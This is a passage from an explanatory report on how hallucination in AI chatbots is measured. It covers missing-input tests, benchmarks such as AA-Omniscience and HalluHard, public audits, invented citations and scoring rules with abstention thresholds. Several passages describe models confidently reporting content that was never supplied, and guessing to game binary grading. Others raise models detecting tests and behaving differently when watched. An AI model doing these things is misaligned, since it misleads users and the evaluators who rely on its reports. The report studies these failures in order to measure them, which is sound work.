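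FAITH resembles the Bing case in testing whether a model can take the right number from a crowded financial document. But its results do not show how often a model picks the wrong year or confuses a reported figure with an adjusted one. The surrounding sentence also specifies which number to find, whereas a model writing a summary chooses the figures and writes the labels itself. The companies filed these reports in 2024, so some models may have seen them in training, in which case memory would have raised their scores.

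A low error rate per figure can still leave many summaries with a mistake. If a model gets 97% of figures right, as Claude did on lookups, and its errors are independent, an 18-figure summary has a 42% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁸). OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 on users' financial and tax questions, with web browsing on. If that is the share of claims that are wrong, the chance of an error in 18 claims is still as high as 17%. That test used another language model to check the answers against the web, so it measured factual errors, not faithfulness to a particular document.

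### Answers about documents that never arrived

Sometimes the model receives no document at all, because an upload fails or the user forgets the attachment. OpenAI tested a similar case by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025).

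OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting the problem. OpenAI removed important content from some requests, and in other tasks it disabled the web browser or made the browser return error codes. The tests closely resemble this training, so GPT-5 might have done worse with other kinds of missing input.

The improvement on missing images did not last. In December 2025, OpenAI published results for the next two models, split by how strictly the prompt specified the form of the answer.

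| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, strict output rules | | | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient output rules | | | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing charts, not split | 86.7% | 9% | | |
| Browsing tool that returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI attributed part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which, if followed, leave no room to report that the chart is missing. These output rules explain only part of the increase, because GPT-5.1 had the same kind of prompt and its rate was the same with strict and lenient rules. GPT-5.2 also answered more than half the questions when the rules were lenient. The results for broken browsing tools are more encouraging for systems that retrieve documents from the web. That rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5 and stayed near 10% in the next two models.

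A more recent model also had trouble noticing gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for missing information less often than GPT-5.2 in tests on health conversations. Anthropic runs a similar test for what it calls input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing content, such as absent attachments, and 500 that require tools the model does not have.

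Other companies' models make the same error. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 subject areas but supplied no images. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions typical of benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to give a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis.

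Asadi and colleagues distinguish these "mirages" from hallucinations because the model invents the whole input, not just some details. But a description of an invented chest X-ray is still a plausible statement without support, so it fits the usual definition of a hallucination.

Their second finding affects how to interpret tests on documents. They gave four leading models the questions from six image benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The models could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

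A high score therefore does not prove that a model used its input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a model may ignore an image it has been given, and that its answer alone will not reveal this. The paper compares each model's answers with and without the image as indirect evidence of whether the image mattered. The same control would be useful for financial tests. If models could restore many of FAITH's hidden numbers without seeing the tables, part of their score would reflect memory or guesswork.

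Ordinary software can detect a missing file, though it can't detect most other causes of hallucination. A program can check whether an upload succeeded or a page returned any text before it prompts the model for a summary. It is much harder to detect that a file arrived but lacks the paragraph that answers the question.

### Which causes fit Bing's errors

Bing probably had at least some of the text of the companies' releases, because its correct figures almost certainly came from them. Having too little of that text best explains most of the remaining errors. Bing never abstained, and two thirds of the items in its summary and comparison were wrong, mislabelled or unsupported. On the hand-labelled questions from Joren and colleagues, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 40% to 81% of their answers wrong when the text was insufficient, and at most 15% wrong when it was sufficient. Bing's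 model was older, so it may have made more errors with complete text. But Gemma 2, a much smaller model, got only 26% of its answers wrong with sufficient text.

Microsoft's plan to send four times as much grounding data also suggests that the model had seen only an excerpt of Gap's release. More data would not have supplied the three full-year forecasts, because the release did not contain them. But with the complete release, the model could have established that they were absent, whereas from an excerpt it could not tell whether they appeared further on.

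Snowballing may have contributed to the same three errors. Bing first stated that Gap had "reaffirmed" its full-year guidance and then gave the figures. Once that opening was in the input, specific forecasts were much more likely to follow than a statement that Gap had given none. Snowballing does not explain the errors in the comparison table well, because one company's cash balance does not imply the other's earnings per share.

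The gross margin error was probably one of labelling, because Bing took the reported figure from the release and called it adjusted.

Bing's model might have recalled the figures that match older releases, such as Lululemon's earnings of $1.65 a share, from memory. But models usually follow a clear passage when nothing else in the input contradicts it. If Bing's model did rely on memory, the correct figure was probably either missing from the input or accompanied by an older release. Either way, the underlying fault would be in the text the system supplied.

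No public record shows which of these happened. Researchers could test the explanations on another model by giving it the whole release, then only the opening lines, then the whole release together with an older one, and counting the errors each time. These tests could not establish what text Bing's model received in February 2023.

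## How often current systems hallucinate in benchmarks and in public use

Published hallucination rates for models released since 2025 range from about 1% to more than 90%. The models do differ, but much of that range comes from benchmark makers using different definitions of an error and different denominators.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20. Its 20 wrong answers make up

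- 20 ÷ 100 = 20% of all the questions
- 20 ÷ 80 = 25% of the answers it gave
- 20 ÷ 40 = 50% of the questions it did not get right.

The 20% is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions will get a false answer. The 25% is the chance that an answer is false, given that the model answers at all. The 50% is how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than no answer, when it fails to give the right one.

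That last figure can rise when a model improves. If the developer teaches the model the 20 facts it had declined to guess, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The number of false answers stays the same, but the rate rises from 50% to 100%.

### AA-Omniscience and the newest models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as business, health, law and software. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

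Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the newest results. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate on this definition is those 12% divided by the 21% it did not get right, or about 57%, give or take six points for rounding. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the two lowest rates, at 4%.

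Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, described Carbon as hallucinating "at 4.2% on factual questions". But the 4.2% applies only to the questions Carbon did not get right, so its share of wrong answers over the whole test is lower. Voss also reported that Carbon was among the models with at least 45% right. Its net score cannot be above 64, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top places with 67, 65 and 64. Carbon's accuracy is therefore between 45% and about 66%, and the other figures for Carbon follow from that range.

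| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 79% | 45% to 66% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | About 12% | 1% to 2% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | About 13% | 2% to 5% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | About 57% | 4.2% |

The third row leaves out partly right answers. Carbon makes fewer errors by every measure, but it leaves a third to a half of the questions without a full answer. Fable leads on net score because a right answer cancels out a wrong one. If each wrong answer subtracted four points, Carbon would lead even at the bottom of its range.

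A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate in the newest results, at 8%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A rate of 1% means that, of every 100 questions the model didn't answer correctly, it declined to answer or was partly right on 99.

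Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. In the earlier set of results with MiniCPM5-1B, the top score was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has since risen to 67, even though version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

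Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published than on those it keeps private. If developers had trained their models on the published questions, the models should have scored higher on them than on the private ones.

### Short answers, long answers and summaries

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions in the safeguard experiment by Kalai and colleagues, sorts answers into right, wrong and not attempted. Its developers and users normally give each as a share of all questions. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of those questions that Google researchers released in 2025. Its headline score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using the harmonic mean. For the example model these shares are 60% and 75%, and the score is

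2 × 60 × 75 ÷ (60 + 75) = 66.7.

Subtracting that from 100 would not give a hallucination rate, because a refusal lowers the score too.

Tests of long answers usually report hallucinations as a share of the separate claims made. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version on LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of concepts or objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. Without web access, its hallucination rates were 1.1% and 1.4% on the two parts of LongFact and 3.7% on FActScore. With browsing, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%. These topics are well documented on the web, which helps keep the rates low.

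Tests of grounded summaries count faithfulness errors. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has models summarise documents and uses another model to check for statements the document does not support. Its rate is the share of summaries that fail this check. In late 2025 it switched to a larger and harder set of documents, so scores from before and after aren't comparable. Voss gives a rate of 7% for GPT-5.4 on the July 2026 leaderboard. A summary that adds a true fact from the model's memory can fail Vectara's test, whereas AA-Omniscience never counts a true answer as a hallucination.

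Google's FACTS benchmark includes a similar test, in which a model uses a long document to answer a request. Judge models reject answers that avoid the request, then check whether the document supports the rest. The score is the share of answers that pass both checks, so both unhelpful and invented answers lower it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raised the objection that Google's own model came first on a benchmark Google had built. It also credited the researchers with precautions, such as keeping a set of questions private and inviting other developers to submit models.

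### HalluHard and web search

Short factual questions no longer distinguish the best models when they can search the web. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming.

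Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim. For the first three subjects, the procedure is as follows:

1. A model splits each answer into claims that have a citation, and the researchers sample five of them.
2. A judge model searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs.
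3. The claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support what the answer attributes to it.

The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the researchers score each one as a whole, and a response fails if it contains even one invented package or function. The published average therefore combines rates per claim with rates per response.

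GPT-5's reasoning version got about 1% of its claims wrong on LongFact but had an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard. Part of the gap comes from HalluHard's harder questions, and part from its stricter rule, under which a true claim fails if the cited paper doesn't contain it. The 64.8% is therefore not the share of claims that are false.

The results with and without web search (in percent) can support opposite headlines:

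| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search lowered both models' average rates and halved Claude's. But the rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming. These increases are weak evidence that search does harm, because each model had at most 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming responses. Differences of 2.1 and 3.3 points could easily arise by chance in samples of that size, especially as claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. The falls on research and medicine were large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.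 On this evidence search helps, but about a third of claims still lack proper support.

Search helps models find real sources much more than it helps them describe those sources accurately. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, the share with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs it could not open from its search results, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to report accurately.

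Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn on subjects that required citations but fell in programming, apparently because programming requests get narrower as a project goes on.

The judge model adds further uncertainty. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers and agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about content. The judge agreed with them on 87.9%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a hallucination rate of 30% from one of 60%, but not to rank two models a couple of points apart. The models in the paper are also about a year old, and their hallucination rates on the benchmark fell with each generation.

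### Things that do not exist

Some benchmarks measure hallucination by asking for something impossible, so that any straightforward answer is wrong. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 such programming requests. Some requests named a software package that nobody has published, and others asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm. The models produced ungrounded code 54% of the time and refused 31%. Two thirds of the hallucinations came without any caveat.

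One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an invented package that supposedly loaded a program's settings from a file. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, usage examples and a security tip. Following such advice can be dangerous because attackers register package names that models tend to invent.

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements, hallucinating 32% of the time, compared with 84% for the smallest models. The improvement was smaller for fictional packages and features that sounded real, from 88% to 61%. The models caught misspelled package names 86% of the time but accepted correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time. In 1,547 responses to the 91 solvable requests in the control group, they wrongly refused only once.

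Fan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In a separate set of 350 short questions, the models they tested were more likely to abstain on made-up artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. They suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, which encourages the model to guess. But they asked directly about the items, whereas many of the programming requests mentioned a fake package in passing as part of a task. Dasu and colleagues found that wording a request as routine work instead of a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 points. They also tested only open-weight models, so the leading closed models may have lower rates.

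The wording of a request can affect outcomes more than the choice of model. In the same experiment, differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. Changing a benchmark's questions could therefore change a model's score more than releasing a new version of the model would.

The ranking of two models can reverse from one task to another. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June blog post by arrowtsx (2026), lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 86% for GPT-5.5. *HALC-Bench*, by Dilmegani, tested whether models would invent evidence for a metric that a long document did not contain. GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the time and Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%. GPT-5.5 usually guessed when it lacked a fact from memory, yet it was better than Opus 4.8 at noticing that a document lacked a number. Bing failed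 at this second task when it supplied three full-year forecasts that Gap's release did not contain.

### Audits of chatbots that the public uses

Auditors test finished products, including their search tools and hidden instructions, and usually have people grade the answers. Some of the first audits came within weeks of the Bing launch. Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, examined Bing's answers to questions about the news in February 2023. Willison (2023), in *Can We Trust Search Engines with Generative AI?*, highlighted an answer that dated a train derailment in Ohio to 9 February instead of 3 February. As with Gap's margins, Bing gave the wrong date without any sign of doubt.

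Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang did a larger study the same year, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat and three other services and paid crowd workers to compare the answers with the cited pages. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Like HalluHard's figures, these measure whether the cited sources support the answers.

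In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of a Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers, and it never declined to answer.

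Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt to its publisher. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested a more ordinary use, asking questions about the news, in an audit published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the roughly 3,000 answers they graded. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

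The 20% figure is closer to a hallucination rate than the 45% that is often quoted as one, though even the 20% includes answers that had once been true. The graders were well placed to spot errors in news they covered themselves. They also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, which could have made them stricter than other readers about missing attribution.

### Invented citations in courts and journals

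Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI, most often citations to cases that don't exist. Voss reports that a public tracker, apparently this one, listed 1,598 cases by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Voss describes all of them as American, but Charlotin's database also covers other countries. In one of the costlier cases, a court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 over briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight made-up quotations.

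The increase does not show that models invent citations more often. Like the lists of publicised launch errors, the database cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Suppose AI helped with 100,000 filings in one year and 2 million in the next. If 0.2% of the first group and 0.07% of the second ended up in the database, the number of cases added each year would rise from 200 to 1,400 even though the rate fell by almost two thirds.

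Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection, including the valid ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. The number of references to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025.

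That is about 0.13% of all 111 million references, and the share for 2025 must be higher because the collection also covers earlier years. People found and typed many of the references themselves, so the share doesn't measure how often language models make errors. The timing of the rise points to AI rather than human error, as does its concentration in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose style suggests machine assistance. Yin also found that preprint moderation and journal publication removed only a fraction of the false references.

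### Findings that have faded

The best-known evidence that chatbots invent references is out of date. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Some still invented references, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely did.

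Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, retested this finding and 49 other widely cited ones on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up, fitted a trend to the results by release date, and compared the trend's value at the end of September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

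| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long inputs |
| Weakened | 17 | Inventing package names, hallucinating on niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Model judges favouring their own output |

An "expired" effect may still be present. If the effect is the share of references that are invented, a rate of 55% would count as expired at 11%, which is still one reference in nine. The rate fell much further for the leading models, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that it is at or near zero. But Queen and Zou point out that a fitted trend can hide individual models that still do badly.

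Choosing widely cited findings also somewhat favours ones that fade. Findings are often cited partly because their effects are large, and unusually large effects tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiment. That can't explain a fall from 55% to almost nothing, but it may account for some of the 17 weakened findings. The 50 findings also cover topics such as flattery and bias, so the 44% that expired is not an estimate for hallucination research alone.

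Slow publication adds to the problem. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 AI studies, estimated the age of the newest model tested in each. That model was about 21 days old in a December 2025 paper on finance exams and about 191 days old in another study. Turner found an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

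### Real sources, wrong claims

The retests by Queen and Zou and the audit by Yin cover different models and periods, which could explain why their results appear to conflict. A paper posted in 2025 may contain references from a 2024 chatbot, and many authors use free or older versions. Even if chatbots invent fewer references per answer, the total could keep rising if enough more people use them. The newest models may therefore rarely invent references while journals and courts keep finding thousands of them.

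Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never produce a false reference, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from such tools and found that the remaining problems were small mistakes copied from the index and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

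This agrees with HalluHard, where search removed most of the faulty references but fewer of the misdescribed ones, and with the low citation support that human graders found in 2023. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found a similar pattern when it tested automatic checkers for court filings. GPT-5 with access to legal databases caught every nonexistent case but only 84.0% of the passages that misrepresented a real one. Databases like Charlotin's probably also miss a larger share of misdescribed cases than of nonexistent ones, because an opponent can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up but has to read the judgment to see that it was misdescribed.

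### Why audits look worse than benchmarks

The 4% rate on AA-Omniscience and the 45% of news answers with problems are not directly comparable, because they were measured differently in almost every respect. One of the main differences is the unit counted. Bing's summary and comparison were wrong, mislabelled or unsupported on 12 of 18 items, or 67%. The broadcasters' method counts answers with at least one significant problem, and by that method both answers failed, a rate of 100%. For long answers, the rate per answer will normally be well above the rate per claim.

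The questions also differ. AA-Omniscience questions cover settled facts, and the model can decline to answer. To answer questions about news, a chatbot has to find the latest reports, choose between conflicting ones and credit them properly. A model could recall facts accurately and recognise when it doesn't know something, but still summarise an outdated article, and a test without documents wouldn't reveal that grounding problem.

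Some of the gap is also due to timing. The EBU and BBC collected their answers in the middle of 2025, before any of the models at the top of the current AA-Omniscience results existed. Scores on that benchmark have improved since then, and invented references have become less common, so today's products would probably do better on the same news questions. It is harder to estimate how much better, because the errors that have declined fastest are those a program can check by looking them up, while most of the broadcasters' complaints were about sourcing, which a person has to check by reading both the answer and the source.

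## How reliability could be measured before release

Most of these audits examined products that the public was already using. To learn before release how often its chatbot will misreport a document, a company has to run it on many documents and check the results, which it doesn't have to do to prepare a demonstration.

### Why a demonstration is not a test

A flawless demonstration can come from a very unreliable product, because the team recording it can repeat it until the result looks good. If half of all runs contain an error, the chance that five runs all contain one is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the team has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean recording. If nine runs in ten contain an error, twenty attempts still give an 88% chance.

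The recording of Bing that Microsoft showed contained errors, and a faulty run is stronger evidence about reliability than a clean one. If fewer than 5% of runs on the Gap question had gone wrong, a single recording would have had less than a 5% chance of showing an error, and picking the best of several would have lowered that chance further. The recording is weaker evidence about other questions, because Brereton drew attention to the worst answer in the demonstration.

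### How many trials a claim needs

If a system makes an error in a share p of independent trials, the chance of n trials without any error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a system with a 1% error rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without an error. Showing a rate below 5% takes 59 error-free trials, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one error turns up, the tester needs 473 trials in total to support the 1% claim.

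A good system can fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error, so a company that expects a few errors should plan a larger test that allows for them. Testing several versions also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. If a company tests ten versions that each have a 1% error rate and releases whichever one passes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. This is the same selection problem as in the demonstration, and the company can correct for it by testing the chosen version again on new questions.

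The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred figures from 30 earnings releases don't count as 300 independent trials, because a release in an unusual format may cause errors in all ten of its figures. If the correlation between errors in the same release is 0.3, the usual statistical correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, leaving the equivalent of about 81 independent figures.

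Errors also add up across a table, as in the earlier example of an 18-figure summary. If each of ten figures is 98% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

If each figure in a ten-figure table has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the table contains an error depends on how the errors are distributed. It would be 2% if errors always occurred together, so that a table was either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 20% if no table ever contained two errors. If errors were independent, each figure would have to be 99.9% reliable for 99% of tables to be free of errors, and showing that would require testing about 3,000 figures and finding no errors.

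Independence also matters when a second model checks the first. Suppose a model gets 2% of figures wrong and a checker generally misses a tenth of errors. That should leave 0.2% of figures wrong. But if the checker is a copy of the model and misses half of the model's errors, 1% of figures would still be wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave a misleading result.

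### Penalties tied to a stated threshold

A test that counted only errors would favour a chatbot that refused every request, so the score has to reward right answers as well. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

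p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Because 1 − t is positive, answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. At t = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, and the rule becomes binary grading.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) applies the same rule, and its figures imply penalties of 3 and 9. The table shows the expected score for answering.

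| Chance of being right | t = 0 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model with an 80% chance of being right should therefore answer at t = 0.75 and abstain at t = 0.9.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, two models each know 60 of 100 answers, and the model that guesses on the rest wins 64 to 60 under binary grading. At t = 0.75, each of its 36 wrong answers loses 3 points, so it scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the model that abstains still scores 60.

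Under this rule, Bing would have scored far lower than a blank page, which scores zero. If all 12 faulty items in its summary and comparison count as wrong, its score is 6 − 12 × 3 = −30 at t = 0.75 and 6 − 12 × 9 = −102 at t = 0.9.

Examiners have used similar rules for people. Kalai and colleagues cite India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, which penalised wrong answers or gave partial credit for blanks. Those exams announced the penalty in advance, so candidates knew when a guess was worthwhile.

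### Who sets the threshold

The choice of t affects which system scores higher. Suppose one system gets 85 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, while another gets 60 right and 2 wrong and leaves 38 unanswered. At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, the first scores 70 and the second 58. At t = 0.75, where a wrong answer loses three points, the first scores 40 and the second 54. A developer could therefore pick the threshold that favors its own model.

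Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, which varies with the application and the user. They argue that the penalty values can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them, because one model could then be the best at every threshold. Publishing results for several thresholds would largely prevent developers from picking a favourable one.

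That reply works for a leaderboard, but a company releasing a product for a particular purpose still has to decide how much an error matters. If it judges that one wrong figure in an earnings summary does as much harm as nine right ones do good, the threshold is 0.9. Users won't normally type a threshold into a chatbot, so the company would also have to build its threshold into the product and test that version.

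Three categories may also be too few. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats all errors alike, though a rounding error in a profit figure is much less serious than an invented forecast. The rule also has no category for answers that are hedged or omit a doubtful detail. A tester could set different penalties for different errors, but would then have more values to justify.

### Whether models follow the threshold

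A model might also learn to abstain whenever it detects this kind of test, regardless of the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) looked for this in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0.

At t = 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models were mostly responding to the wording rather than to the risk, which the rise from 20% to 91% alone would not have shown.

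Moon then gave each model one of its own answers, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, so the model didn't have to estimate its own accuracy. It only had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Poor estimates of their own accuracy therefore can't fully explain why they failed to respond to the threshold.

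Larger commercial models have done little better in some tests. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, almost never abstained, even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice on most questions. The researchers then withheld any answer for which the model's stated confidence was too low given the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models listed, but all ten would still have done better by abstaining on every question.

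Four leading models did abstain more at higher thresholds when Kalai and colleagues tested them in early 2026, so the results are mixed. Training can also make models respond more strongly to the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found one reason earlier attempts had failed. A common training method compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how widely those rewards vary. If half the answers are abstentions worth 0 and half are errors worth −1, the rewards become +1 and −1. They become the same values if the errors are worth −9, so the larger penalty doesn't change what the model learns from these answers.

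He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards to keep training stable. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested.

These experiments suggest that a tester can make the test harder to game by asking the same questions at several thresholds, including some that the developer did not use in training. As t rises, the model should never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold, and the accuracy of its answers should stay above t. In Moon's tests without the added line, models broke the first rule on up to 40% of questions. A model that passes both checks may still behave differently with ordinary users, so the tester also needs questions that don't look like a test.

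### Claims, answers and repeated runs

A company also has to decide whether to count errors per claim or per answer. In the example with ten figures, the error rate is 2% per claim and 18% per answer, and publishing only the per-claim rate would mislead an analyst who copies the whole table.

An average can also hide a high error rate on one type of figure. Suppose nine figures in ten are simple lookups that a system gets right 99.8% of the time, and the tenth is an adjusted figure that it gets right 92% of the time. The system's average accuracy is 99%, but it gets about one adjusted figure in 12 wrong. Separate results for each type of figure would show this, and a company could set a minimum accuracy for the worst type as well as for the average.

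Most benchmarks run each question once, so they don't measure how much results vary between runs. The table compares two imaginary systems on 100 tasks. One always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20. The other has an 80% chance of success on each task every time it runs.

| | Same 80 tasks every time | 80% chance on every task |
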